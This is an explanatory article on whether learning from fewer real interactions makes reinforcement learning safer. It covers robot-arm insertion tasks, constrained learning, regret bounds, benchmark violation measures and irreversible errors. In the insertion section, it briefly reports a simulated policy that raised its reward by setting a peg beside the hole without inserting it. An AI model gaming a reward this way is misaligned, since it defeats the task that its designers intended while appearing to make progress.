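# Sample efficiency and safety in real-world reinforcement learning

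## What is sample efficiency, and what would make it a safety property?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes its behaviour to score higher. Researchers have used it to play games, steer robots, cool data centres and choose what a recommender system shows its users. A program learning this way will take some bad actions. Much of the learning happens in simulation, where a bad action does no harm, but in the real world it can break a machine or injure a person.

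Sample efficiency is the ability to learn from few trials. A learner that needs fewer trials has fewer chances to go wrong, but whether that makes it safer depends on which trials we count and what we mean by "safer."

### A robot arm and a USB connector

Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, trained a Franka robot arm to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a slot without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas of a motherboard. Ten times a second, the control program receives the *state*, a description of the situation that consists of two small camera images and nineteen numbers for the gripper's position, speed, opening and contact forces. It responds with an *action*, here the pose that the gripper should move to next. The *reward* is a number that encodes the task, for example one when the connector sits in the slot and zero until then. The *policy* is the rule that turns states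 into actions. Learning means adjusting the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards usually counting a little less than early ones. One attempt lasts at most 120 actions, or twelve seconds.

An untrained policy can't show which movements will earn the reward, so the arm has to try some whose results nobody can predict, which is called *exploration*. In a video game, exploration uses computing time, but Shithil and Liu note that on a real arm it can cause excessive contact forces, damaged objects and failures that a person has to step in and fix.

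Insertion is a common test for robots that learn on real hardware. *USER* (2026), a software system for such learning, points out that the slot stays in place, so a program can check success and reset the arm automatically. Insertion also gives a simple example of a reward that can increase when the robot fails at the task. In *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) tried a reward in simulation that grew as a peg came closer to its final position. When the policy failed to get the peg into a tight hole, it put the peg down beside the hole at nearly the right height, which raised the reward.

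### What counts as a sample

A *real interaction* is one action that the learner takes in an environment where people or equipment can come to harm. *Sample efficiency* is how few real interactions a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, whose list of nine obstacles to practical use has limited samples and safety constraints as separate entries, wrote the measure as

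$$J_{\text{eff}} = \min |D| \quad \text{such that} \quad R(\text{Train}(D)) > R_{\min}$$

Here $D$ is the data from the learner's interactions, $|D|$ is the amount of data, $R(\text{Train}(D))$ is the policy's performance after training on it, and $R_{\min}$ is the required performance. A lower $J_{\text{eff}}$ is better. Theorists often use a related measure, regret, which is the total reward lost while learning compared with acting well from the start.

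Any claim about sample efficiency has to include the required level of performance, because the gap between two methods can change with that level. Everett, Gunter and colleagues (2026), in *SymmGrid*, trained a real arm to insert pegs and compared their method with SERL, a software suite for sample-efficient learning on hardware. Their method reached 90 per cent success about four minutes before SERL did, but 96.4 per cent only about two and a half minutes before. On a harder task, moving a soft ball between two trays, their method took 5,851 steps to reach 60 per cent success in training, while SERL took 10,000. One can also fix the budget and compare the results, as Shithil and Liu did with three-hour sessions. At ten actions a second, such a session allows at most 108,000 real interactions.

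Elapsed time is different from sample efficiency. *Event2Reward* (2026), a method for giving robots more informative rewards, measured how long one insertion task took to reach its first ten successes in a row, including resets and the collection of warm-up data. A quicker reset would shorten that time even if the learner took just as many actions. Computation is also a separate measure, and it can rise as the number of interactions needed falls. Shithil and Liu's set-up made four updates to the task policy's networks for every new interaction, using more computation to improve sample efficiency.

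The widest gap is between real and simulated steps. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a collection of simulated robot tasks, reports about 121,000 steps a second for a peg-insertion task on one A100 graphics processor. At that speed, a billion steps take 2.3 hours. *Fabrica* (2025), a system for two-armed assembly, trains policies for up to 50 million steps in under two hours. *Blind Precise Assembly* (2026) used 12,288 simulated worlds in parallel, and the peg-insertion policies studied in simulation passed 99 per cent success by 242 million steps. A single real arm, at the same fifty actions a second, would need 56 days without a pause to take that many steps. Bronars, Park and colleagues trained the policy for their real arm on a wider range of simulated parts, with no real data, and it inserted the peg in 173 of 237 trials. Ma and colleagues also trained only in simulation, and their policy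 succeeded in 152 of 160 real insertions of plugs, gears and connectors that were new to it.

A policy trained for a billion steps entirely in simulation is very inefficient in total samples, but it uses no real interactions, so its training exposes nobody to harm. Any exposure begins when a real arm running the policy first touches a part. The training time can also be short. *ZeroBot* (Kapelyukh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built a simulation from a single view of an object, trained a policy in it for 119 seconds on average, and then ran the policy on a real arm with 87 per cent success. The fastest peg-insertion policy of Everett and colleagues took 16.6 minutes to reach full success, and all its practice was on a real arm. Training times alone don't show where the practice took place. *WorldSample* (2026), which combines practice on a real robot with a learned simulator, reports success,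 training time and real steps separately. Of these, the number of real steps is the measure that matters for harm during training.

### Where sample efficiency comes from

A learner can get by with fewer real interactions for several reasons, and most systems combine them.

- Reusing stored data: the learner keeps a record of past interactions and trains on each one many times. Everett and colleagues also turned each recorded peg-insertion step into 729 versions on a 27-by-27 grid of positions, since the same movement works a few centimetres to the left.
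- Learning a model: the learner fits a predictor of what the environment will do next, then plans or practises inside the predictor, as in *WorldSample*.
- Pretraining: learning starts from a policy or a vision system that other data has already shaped. *Event2Reward* started three of its tasks from π0, an existing robot policy.
- Demonstrations: a person performs the task first and the learner starts from the recordings. Shithil and Liu used fifty for the USB task, Everett and colleagues twenty for peg insertion, and *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for a single one.
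- Directed exploration: the learner favours actions that will teach it the most over random ones. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *ActSafe*, pick the policies whose results their learned model is least certain about.

Different ways of improving sample efficiency may affect safety differently. Demonstrations tend to keep the first attempts close to movements that a person has already made without trouble. Directed exploration sends the learner towards situations where its predictions are poorest, which is why As and colleagues allow only policies that stay within the cost limit under a pessimistic estimate. A learned model moves practice off the hardware, but safety then depends heavily on the model's accuracy. So two learners with the same $J_{\text{eff}}$ may carry quite different risks.

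### Reward, cost and a limit

Nothing in the definition of sample efficiency refers to harm. An action that brushes the slot and an action that crushes the connector each add one to the count. To keep track of harm, researchers use *constrained reinforcement learning*, which adds a second number to the reward. This is the *cost*. As and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns reward for getting closer to its destination and incurs a cost of one for each collision. Shithil and Liu use a signal that is one when a violation occurs and zero otherwise, and on the real arm they take it from force thresholds, forbidden regions or a person's annotations. The problem is then

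$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $J_r$ the expected total reward over an attempt, $J_c$ the expected total cost and $d$ the limit.

Subtracting the cost from the reward would let a policy make up for damage by collecting more reward. If a successful insertion earns one point and a broken connector loses half a point, a policy that breaks a connector on every successful attempt still gains half a point each time. A separate limit on the cost rules that policy out however much reward it collects.

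The limit applies to an average, so $d = 0.1$ permits one collision in every ten attempts. It may also apply only to the finished policy. According to As and colleagues, many methods for constrained problems relax the requirement during learning, when a real arm is clumsiest. *Safe exploration* means keeping harm within a limit throughout learning while still trying unfamiliar actions, and it requires a starting point. *ActSafe* comes with a proof that, with high probability, every training episode stays within the limit, but the proof assumes that the designers can supply at least one policy that is already safe.

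Counting unsafe events separately from success can show when a method learns more without causing less harm. In the three-hour USB sessions, SERL ended with 71 per cent success after an average of 56 unsafe events, while SAC, an older general-purpose algorithm, ended with 61 per cent after 49. With three runs per method, the difference of seven events is within the noise. Shithil and Liu's own system, which replaces an action when a learned predictor rates it as dangerous or too unfamiliar to judge, reached 83 per cent success with 15 unsafe events.

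### Two meanings of "safety property"

The term "safety property" already has an exact meaning in program verification, which treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. A *safety property* requires that some bad thing never happens, such as "The contact force never exceeds 20 newtons." Any violation occurs within a finite part of the run, and nothing later can undo it. *Defining liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defined the counterpart, a *liveness property*, which requires that something good eventually happens. "The connector eventually goes in" is an example. No finite observation can refute it, because the connector might still go in later. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

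Under this definition, a sample-efficiency requirement can be a safety property, but the classification isn't useful. The requirement "the arm makes its first successful insertion within 20,000 interactions" is a safety property because a violation is evident once 20,000 interactions have passed without a success. But "the arm breaks a connector within its first hundred attempts" is a safety property for the same reason. The definition concerns how a violation can be detected, so the "bad thing" can be anything, including the absence of an accident. It also classifies each run only as compliant or not, whereas the harm a learner does depends on how often and how badly things go wrong over many runs.

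The debate over fast learning therefore needs a more ordinary definition of a safety property, as a feature of a learning system that reduces harm to people or equipment, either while the system learns or once it is in use.

### Three readings of the claim

"Sample-efficient learners are safer" can still mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

The strongest version of the claim is that any learner that needs few real interactions is safe for that reason alone. An engineer who had measured $J_{\text{eff}}$ would then not need a separate safety test. A single efficient learner that did serious harm would refute this claim.

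A more cautious claim is that sample efficiency lowers expected harm when all else is equal. If two learners have the same task, hazards, chance of an accident at each action and final policy, but one needs half as many real interactions, that one should do less harm on average, though it could still have the worse accident on a given day. If so, reducing the number of samples directly improves safety. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation*, say that methods with safety constraints often need extensive interaction before they find a safe policy, and report a method that needs 25 to 29 per cent fewer samples than competing methods. How widely the claim applies depends on how often all else is equal, since demonstrations and directed exploration change which actions the learner takes as well as how many.

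The claim can also mean that, among the systems people actually build, the efficient ones tend to be safer, whatever the reason. Evidence for this has to come from comparing real systems, and safety could be causing the efficiency. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) finds that filters which block unsafe actions before they happen also save samples, because the learner wastes fewer attempts on failures. It reports savings of 30 to 60 per cent on balancing a pendulum and on following a car, measured in samples needed to reach a safety threshold, not a level of skill. In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), a learned predictor of danger reduced the chance of safety incidents and also made learning faster and steadier. When the researchers adapted the system to rotating a cube, however, the predictor could be too cautious, which led to fewer failures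 than an unconstrained learner had but worse performance on the task.

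## Does learning from fewer interactions reduce harm during learning?

The total harm a learner does depends on how many real interactions it takes and on how dangerous each one is. We can write it as a sum:

$$H = \underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t}_{\text{training}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+m} h_t}_{\text{use}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of real interactions in training, $m$ is the number in later use, and the *harm rate* $h_t$ is the expected harm of interaction $t$. It accounts for both the probability and the severity of harm, so an action with a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking a £10,000 robot arm has a harm rate of £10.

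Better sample efficiency lowers $n$, the number of interactions. A tenfold cut in $n$ reduces training harm to a tenth if the average harm rate stays the same, but training harm increases if that rate rises more than tenfold. The harm rate can also fall while $n$ stays the same. In the USB sessions, every method practised for three hours, so the difference between 56 and 15 unsafe events came from fewer events per hour.

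### A worked example

A learner that needs fewer interactions can still cause more harm during training if it causes harm more often per step. In a hypothetical example, learner A trains for 100,000 steps and causes one harmful event per 10,000 steps, for a total of 10. Learner B trains for only 10,000 steps but causes one event per 500 steps, for a total of 20. B would cause as many events as A if its rate were one per 1,000 steps. If demonstrations kept B's rate down to A's, B would cause only one event.

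Now let each finished policy run for a million steps. The totals depend on how many events each policy still causes in use.

| Events in use, A | Events in use, B | Total, A | Total, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 20 | 5 | 30 | 25 |
| 10 | 50 | 20 | 70 |

In the first row, the two policies are equally safe once trained, so B causes more total harm because of its extra harm during training. In the second row, B's riskier exploration during training exposed it to hazards that A never encountered, and B handles them better afterwards. The two policies' total harm is equal after about 667,000 steps of use. In the last row, B's training ended before it had encountered enough rare hazards. Most of B's harm occurs after training, so $J_{\text{eff}}$ doesn't count it.

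These totals leave out the harm caused by the system that does the job until the learner is ready. Suppose a second machine runs an old controller that causes one event per 5,000 steps, and it switches to the learned policy when training ends. The old controller causes 20 events while A trains, which brings A's total to 30. It causes only 2 while B trains. Both machines then run B's policy for the remaining 90,000 steps, which adds about 2 events at the residual rate in the table's first row and brings B's total to about 24. B now has the lower total because its faster training replaces the old controller sooner. If the old controller caused one event per 100,000 steps instead, the totals would be 11 for A and about 22 for B, and waiting for A would be better.

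### Regret

*Regret* comes closer than sample efficiency to measuring harm during learning. Over $K$ episodes it is

$$R(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(V^{\star} - V^{\pi_k}\right)$$

where $V^{\star}$ is the expected reward of the best policy and $V^{\pi_k}$ that of the policy used in episode $k$. Sample efficiency counts a gentle failure and a wrecked gripper alike, but the wrecked gripper adds more to regret, provided that the reward includes the cost of grippers.

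Regret is a total, so it can't distinguish one patient who loses 100 points from 100 patients who lose one point each. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) raise this problem in *Unifying PAC and Regret* for drug treatment, where a few severe complications are different from many minor side effects. They compare regret with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which limits the number of episodes in which the policy falls short of the best policy by more than some amount $\varepsilon$.

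Neither a regret guarantee nor a PAC guarantee implies the other. An algorithm with the best possible regret may give infinitely many patients the worst treatment, as long as it does so more and more rarely. A PAC algorithm may stop learning once its policy is good enough and then fall short by $\varepsilon/2$ forever. Dann and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can both drive average regret per episode to zero on every two-option problem and satisfy a finite PAC limit for small $\varepsilon$. To drive the average to zero, the learner must keep trying each option indefinitely, in case early results were misleading. Dann and colleagues propose a guarantee that limits the number of mistakes of every size at once, with high probability, and give an algorithm that meets it.

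### Why low regret can slow identification

The clearest conflict between low regret and fast learning appears in the *multi-armed bandit*, a problem with several options, or arms, whose average rewards the learner doesn't know. In each round the learner picks an arm and receives a random reward. After $n$ rounds it recommends one arm for future use. Two kinds of regret then apply:

$$R_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} (\mu^{\star} - \mu_{I_t}) \qquad\qquad r_n = \mu^{\star} - \mu_{J_n}$$

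Here $\mu^{\star}$ is the average reward of the best arm, $I_t$ the arm picked in round $t$, and $J_n$ the recommended arm. The *cumulative regret* $R_n$ is the loss during learning, and the *simple regret* $r_n$ is the loss each time somebody uses the recommendation.

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, proved that a tight guarantee on cumulative regret limits how quickly simple regret can fall. Suppose that a learner's expected cumulative regret never grows faster than some function $\varepsilon(n)$, up to a constant. Then for any three or more success-or-failure arms with different success rates, all below one, there is some ordering of the arms for which

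$$\mathbb{E}\,r_n \ge \frac{\Delta}{2}\, e^{-D\varepsilon(n)}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best arm and the next best, and $D$ is a constant. The best achievable growth is $\varepsilon(n) = \ln n$. Putting that in gives $n^{-D}$, so the simple regret can fall only as a power of $n$. A learner that tries the arms in strict rotation makes it fall exponentially, but its cumulative regret grows in proportion to $n$.

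A learner with low regret can try a poor-looking arm only about $\ln n$ times in $n$ rounds, and sometimes the best arm looks poor because its first few tries failed by bad luck. An arm that succeeds half the time will fail ten times in a row with probability 1 in 1,024, and twenty times in a row with probability about one in a million. A learner that gave a poor-looking arm exactly $\ln n$ tries would reach the tenth try after about 22,000 rounds and the twentieth after about 485 million. Rotating among three arms gives each one twenty tries in 60 rounds.

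Which kind of regret matters depends on who takes part in the test. Bubeck and colleagues contrast a trial for a severe disease, where the participants are ill and a wrong treatment seriously harms them, with a test of face creams, where only the quality of the final product matters much. The cream maker can therefore test each cream in turn. A doctor who rotated through the drugs in the same way would identify the best one sooner in the long run, but the patients who received the others would be worse off.

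The theorem establishes this conflict only for large $n$. For small or moderate $n$, Bubeck and colleagues found that a low-regret method can also make the better recommendation. Low cumulative regret also gives some assurance about the final recommendation, because a learner that recommends each arm with probability equal to the fraction of rounds in which it played that arm has an expected simple regret of exactly $\mathbb{E}R_n/n$. More recent work looks for the best available compromises. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (2026) does this for problems where the learner picks several arms together, and finds that the trade-off depends on how much feedback each choice returns.

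In full reinforcement learning, an action can also lead to a new situation, so the difference can be arbitrarily large. *Beyond No Regret* (Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2021) gives an example in which a good first action leads to a rare state with probability $p$, and a worse first action always leads there. To learn what to do in the rare state, a learner needs on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ visits, where $\Delta$ is now the reward lost by choosing wrongly there. A low-regret learner mostly takes the good first action, so it needs on the order of $1/(p\Delta^2)$ episodes, while a learner that deliberately takes the worse action needs only on the order of $1/\Delta^2$.

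Suppose the rare state is an emergency, with $p = 0.01$ and $\Delta = 0.1$. Ignoring constants, the low-regret learner needs 10,000 episodes and the deliberate one needs 100. The deliberate learner enters emergencies a hundred times as often, so both go through about 100 emergencies before they know the right response. If the harm comes from mishandling emergencies, the two learners do about the same amount of harm. If it comes from entering them, the deliberate learner does about twice as much over the same 10,000 episodes, because its 100 staged emergencies add to about 99 that occur by chance in the other episodes.

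Low regret doesn't reliably mean good sample efficiency. In a worst-case analysis, one can convert a regret guarantee, with little loss, into a limit on the number of samples. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that this conversion fails when the analysis accounts for the particular problem, and finds no clear relationship between regret and the number of samples in that setting.

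### Bounding unsafe episodes by regret

Regret is more useful for safety when the reward contains a large penalty for breaking a safety limit. Every unsafe episode then has high regret, so a learner with little total regret can't have had many of them. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2020), in *Performance and safety of Bayesian model predictive control*, turned this into a theorem:

$$N_{\text{unsafe}} \le \left\lceil \frac{CR(N)}{c_\delta} \right\rceil$$

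The learner keeps a probability distribution over possible models of the system. At the start of each episode it draws one model at random from this distribution and plans with it, and after the episode it updates the distribution. $CR(N)$ is the learner's expected cumulative regret over $N$ episodes, and $c_\delta$ is the least regret that an unsafe episode can have. If total regret is 60 and every unsafe episode contributes at least 5, at most 12 episodes can be unsafe.

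The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The designers supply a prior distribution from which the true system comes, such as known production tolerances.
- Rewards and predicted movements are bounded, and a small error in predicting the next state changes the expected future reward only slightly. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove the second condition for linear systems with suitable rewards and limits. For nonlinear systems they give sufficient conditions but note that these are difficult to verify.
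- A planner that knew the true system would stay inside a tightened limit, at least in expectation. The tightening leaves a safety margin $\delta_0$.
- The penalty weight is at least $(2Tc_R + c_\delta)/\delta_0$, where $T$ is the length of an episode and $c_R$ the largest reward per step. Halving the margin doubles the penalty required.

A very large penalty can also raise the regret, because the penalty is part of the reward, so it doesn't make the bound arbitrarily tight. "Unsafe" refers to the expected state over random disturbances, so one unlucky gust need not make an episode count as unsafe. The regret bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, $N$, so if 100 episodes allowed 10 unsafe ones, 10,000 would allow 100. The number of unsafe episodes can therefore keep rising even as their share falls, in this case from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

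Wabersich and Zeilinger compared their learner, which samples models of the system, with one that always plans using its average estimate. In a simulated search by a drone in strong winds, the learner that sampled models explored more, which made it break the limits more in early episodes but made later episodes safer, much like learner B in the table's second row. In a simulated network of 100 cooling units, sampling models cut cumulative regret by almost half, and both learners kept every temperature within its limit throughout.

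More recent bounds measure the violations directly. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, add up the excess at every step:

$$\text{Viol}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max\{c_h(s_h^k, a_h^k) - \tau,\, 0\}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $c_h$ the average cost of the chosen action and $\tau$ the limit. Averaging costs over the episode would let safe steps cancel unsafe ones. With a limit of 0.5, a policy whose costs alternate between 0 and 1 meets the limit on average, but this sum adds 0.5 at every other step. With Zuo and colleagues' algorithm, both regret and violations grow no faster than roughly the square root of the number of episodes. When every unsafe action exceeds the limit by a clear amount, violations grow far more slowly.

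Their result requires a finite set of states and actions, a known limit, and at least one policy that is safe from the starting state. The learner doesn't have to know that policy, which makes this a weaker requirement than *ActSafe*'s. However, the learner has to find out what is unsafe by trying it, so the violations are small relative to the number of episodes but not zero. Zuo and colleagues also point out that safety limits can make learning easier, because ruling out unsafe actions may remove some of the randomness that hides which safe action is best.

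Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, reached a similar square-root bound on total failures by using a predictor trained to overestimate danger. Before acting, the learner draws actions from its policy until it finds one that the predictor rates as safe enough. The bound holds only if the designers tighten the permitted failure probability during training. In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, the method cut failure rates by up to half compared with earlier methods and performed the tasks about as well or better. A stricter threshold made failures rarer but slowed learning. Even with a threshold of zero, quite a few failures occurred at the start, because a predictor that learns only from failures cannot learn to recognize danger until some have happened.

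### Efficiency and violations on eight simulated tasks

The theory allows efficient learners to be either safer or more dangerous, so finding out which is more common takes experiments. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark that measures learning speed and safety violations in the same training runs. In five of its eight simulated tasks, a robot has to stay out of hazard zones or inside a boundary while it reaches goals, pushes a block, circles a point, moves an arm or walks along a path. The other three limit a humanoid's speed, a humanoid's height and which feet a six-legged robot may put down. Each method trained for 500 million steps per task, with ten random seeds and a cost limit of 25 per episode.

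Tomilin and colleagues compute *reward efficiency* as

$$\text{reward efficiency} = \frac{1}{T} \int_0^T \frac{r(t)}{r_{\text{best}}}\,dt$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward per episode after $t$ steps of training, $T$ is now the total number of training steps, and $r_{\text{best}}$ is the best final reward that any of the constrained methods reached on the task. A method that reaches high reward early scores close to one. The matching formula for *cumulative violation* is

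$$\text{cumulative violation} = \frac{1}{T} \int_0^T \frac{\max(c(t) - d,\, 0)}{d}\,dt$$

where $c(t)$ is the cost per episode after $t$ steps and $d$ the limit. Dividing by the limit and the length of training turns the total into an average overshoot. With a limit of 25, a cost of 37.5 throughout training scores 0.5, and so does a cost of 50 for half of training followed by full compliance.

They report both measures for four methods at the easiest of three difficulty levels. PPOLag subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and raises the weight while the policy exceeds the cost limit. PPOPID adjusts the same weight with a controller designed to damp overshoot. P3O uses a penalty that grows step by step while the policy exceeds the limit, and FOCOPS restricts how far each update can move the policy.

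P3O was the most efficient on average, at 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPOLag and 0.48 for PPOPID. It learned faster than both on five of the eight tasks. It also had the highest cumulative violation on every task where methods broke the limit, except the circling task. On the humanoid speed task, it exceeded the cost limit of 25 by more than 25 on average. It finished that task with a cost of 19.3, so a table of final results would not show the earlier violations. Learning faster early on did not lead to a better final policy on that task either. P3O's final reward was 1,626, while PPOLag and PPOPID both ended above 2,400 and within the limit.

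PPOPID learned about as efficiently as PPOLag on average, but it violated the limit less on every task where either method broke it. On the circling and humanoid speed tasks, it learned faster and was safer, which doesn't fit a simple trade-off between speed and safety. The two methods differed in how they corrected an overshoot, which suggests that some violations come from poor control of the penalty and teach the learner nothing useful.

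FOCOPS was the most efficient method on the block-pushing task and still violated the cost limit less than P3O. On the humanoid speed task, it was the only method that never went over the limit, but it barely learned to walk and ended with a reward of 228. On two other tasks, the low ceiling and the path with hazards, no method ever exceeded the limit, not even PPO, which ignores cost, so faster learning there did not measurably reduce safety.

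Tuning can also raise reward without more interactions. On block-pushing, a smaller cap on each policy update raised the reward of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O from between 25 and 34 to about 81 after the same 300 million steps. Their final costs stayed within about one unit of the limit, so the finished policies didn't become noticeably more dangerous, but Tomilin and colleagues don't report violations during training for those runs.

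Starting from a policy that has already learned to earn reward can make training less safe, because the policy may not have learned to earn it safely. At the hardest level, Tomilin and colleagues first trained a policy with no safety limit and then gave it to the constrained methods as a starting point. On the arm task, all of these methods except FOCOPS exceeded the limit afterwards.

CRAX alone doesn't show whether learning from fewer interactions reduces total harm, because every method takes the same number of steps. Comparing cumulative violation therefore amounts to comparing average rates of excess cost, whereas an efficient learner's advantage is that it can stop early. If P3O reached the required performance in half the steps a rival needed, its total violation up to that point would be lower as long as its average excess cost per step was less than double the rival's. Checking this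 would require comparing the violation each method has accumulated when it first reaches a fixed reward.

The rankings also warrant caution. Even with ten seeds, confidence intervals on the final scores are around 30 per cent on three of the tasks, so the gap between 0.51 and 0.48 means little. The humanoid runs would take a single real robot about 87 days of continuous operation, and the methods could rank differently after a few hours of practice. The comparison also omits learners that plan inside a learned model, some of which are more sample-efficient but commit more safety violations.

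### How a count of violations can hide severity

CRAX's measure of cumulative violation ignores all cost below the limit, so a policy with a cost of 24 per episode gets the same score of zero as a policy with no cost. It also averages costs, which can hide a few very high-cost episodes among many low-cost ones. Another common measure, the *cost rate*, divides the total cost during training by the number of steps. It includes costs below the limit but doesn't distinguish one long violation from several brief ones.

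Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, illustrate this with two paths along the edge of a forbidden zone. Both have similar total cost, but one stays inside the zone for eight steps in a row and the other for at most three. They argue that the long stay is worse, and also less informative, since brief crossings tell the learner where the boundary lies. Their measure, *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* or EMCC, takes the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each attempt and divides it by the attempt's length:

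$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_{D \sim \pi}\left[\max_{\tau \in D} \frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau}\right]$$

$D$ is a batch of attempts made with one version of the policy, $d_\tau^{\max}$ is the length of the longest unsafe run in attempt $\tau$, and $l_\tau$ is the number of steps in that attempt. The paper calculates this measure separately for each third of training.

On the hardest version of a custom navigation task, the algorithms CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, however, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, meaning that WCSAC's longest stays in the unsafe zone took up half an attempt. On a standard circling task, the usual ranking reversed. SAC-Lag entered unsafe states more often than TRPO-Lag but stayed in them for much shorter periods. Its cost rate was 0.33, about twice TRPO-Lag's 0.17, but its EMCC in the middle of training was 0.26,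 compared with 0.77 for TRPO-Lag.

Dividing by episode length also reveals when a method looks safer because its episodes end early. In a task where a one-legged robot has to hop below a speed limit, TRPO-Lag had a lower cost per episode than another method early on, partly because its robot kept falling over and ending the episode. But its EMCC was higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.76.

EMCC can mislead too. On three of the four navigation levels, TRPO-Lag learned to ignore the forbidden zone and drive straight through it by the shortest route. Its unsafe runs were short, so its EMCC scores looked good even though its final cost was around 9 against a limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore read the measure alongside the cost curve. Their results also average only three seeds. The length of a violation is only one part of its severity. A robot arm may hit a person at full speed in a single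 step, and later learning cannot undo the injury.

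## What if a mistake cannot be undone?

Adding up the harm over a run assumes that the run continues after each accident. That is reasonable for a broken connector, which costs some money to replace before the arm tries again. But the run can't continue after a car goes over a cliff or a patient dies. An *irreversible error* is a mistake that no later action can correct. When one such error would end the run, the quantity to measure is the probability of never making one.

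### Survival as a product

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, score each step by the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through all $n$ steps is the product of these scores:

$$P(\text{survival}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - p_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the risk at step $t$. If the risk is 0.001 at every step, a learner that needs 1,000 steps has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving its training. The chance is about 90 per cent for a learner that needs 100 steps and 99 per cent for one that needs ten. Sample efficiency therefore reduces the total risk a great deal, but it can't bring it to zero while any step carries some risk.

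For a small constant risk $p$, the product is close to $e^{-pn}$, so halving the number of steps has about the same effect as halving the risk per step. How much either helps depends on the initial expected number of catastrophes, $pn$. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of survival from 37 to 61 per cent, but halving it from 10 to 5 raises the chance only from 0.005 to 0.7 per cent. In the earlier worked example, learner A caused 10 harmful events in training and learner B caused 20. If a single such event were fatal, both learners would almost certainly fail, so A's better record would have no practical value.

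Risk also keeps accumulating after training. A finished policy with a constant risk per step will eventually fail, however quickly it learned. To have a real chance of surviving indefinitely, a policy needs its risk per step to shrink so fast that the sum over all steps stays finite. If the risk at step $t$ is $0.001/t^2$, the chance of surviving forever is about 99.8 per cent. If it is $0.001/t$, the sum grows without limit and failure is certain, though it may take an extremely long time. A learner that forgets past catastrophes, as neural networks can, may not reduce its risk at either rate.

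Ordinary regret guarantees are too weak when a mistake cannot be undone, because they let the total loss keep growing. A bound that allows 12 unsafe episodes gives no protection if the first one is fatal. Plaut, Zhu and Russell define regret as the gap between the learner's chance of survival and that of a human or program it can consult. They require the total regret to approach zero as the planned length of the run increases.

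### Heaven or Hell

A learner can't meet this requirement without help, as shown by the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025). The learner must choose between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell beforehand which is which.

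Suppose a learner picks the left action with probability $q$. It ends in Hell with probability $q$ if the left action is the ruinous one, and with probability $1-q$ if the right action is. One of these probabilities is at least a half, so every method fails at least half the time in one of the two worlds. Better sample efficiency doesn't help, because the first informative sample comes from the irreversible step.

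Most regret guarantees avoid the problem by assumption. Some assume that somebody resets the learner to its starting state after each episode. Others assume that every state is reachable from every other, so that good behaviour later can make up for any error. But as Plaut and colleagues point out, a robotic vehicle can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. A less obvious approach is to compare the learner only with the best policy from the states it has actually reached. By that standard, a learner trapped where all actions are equally bad is performing optimally.

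### Agents that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that guaranteeing even this lenient standard is dangerous. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if it eventually acts as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. In the strong version, its expected future reward must approach the best available, with probability 1, in every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.

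The theorem also requires that the true environment contain no "heaven", a course of action that brings near-maximal reward forever. Under these conditions, for any event, the agent will with probability 1 either see the event happen or lose the ability to cause it. Losing the ability means that after some point, no recognisable opportunity offers even a small fixed chance of causing the event. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated". The authors use that word because an advanced agent that couldn't destroy itself by any means would have lost much of its ordinary power to act.

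The proof uses environments that the agent can't rule out. Suppose the agent drives off the road ten times, with poor results, and then stops doing so. Some computable environment matches everything it has seen so far but gives maximal reward forever after the eleventh attempt. An agent that never makes that attempt isn't optimal in that environment, so it must try again to meet its guarantee. The same goes for the twelfth attempt and all later ones. If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$, the survival product bounds the chance of surviving $k$ separate attempts by $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, which falls to zero as $k$ grows without limit.

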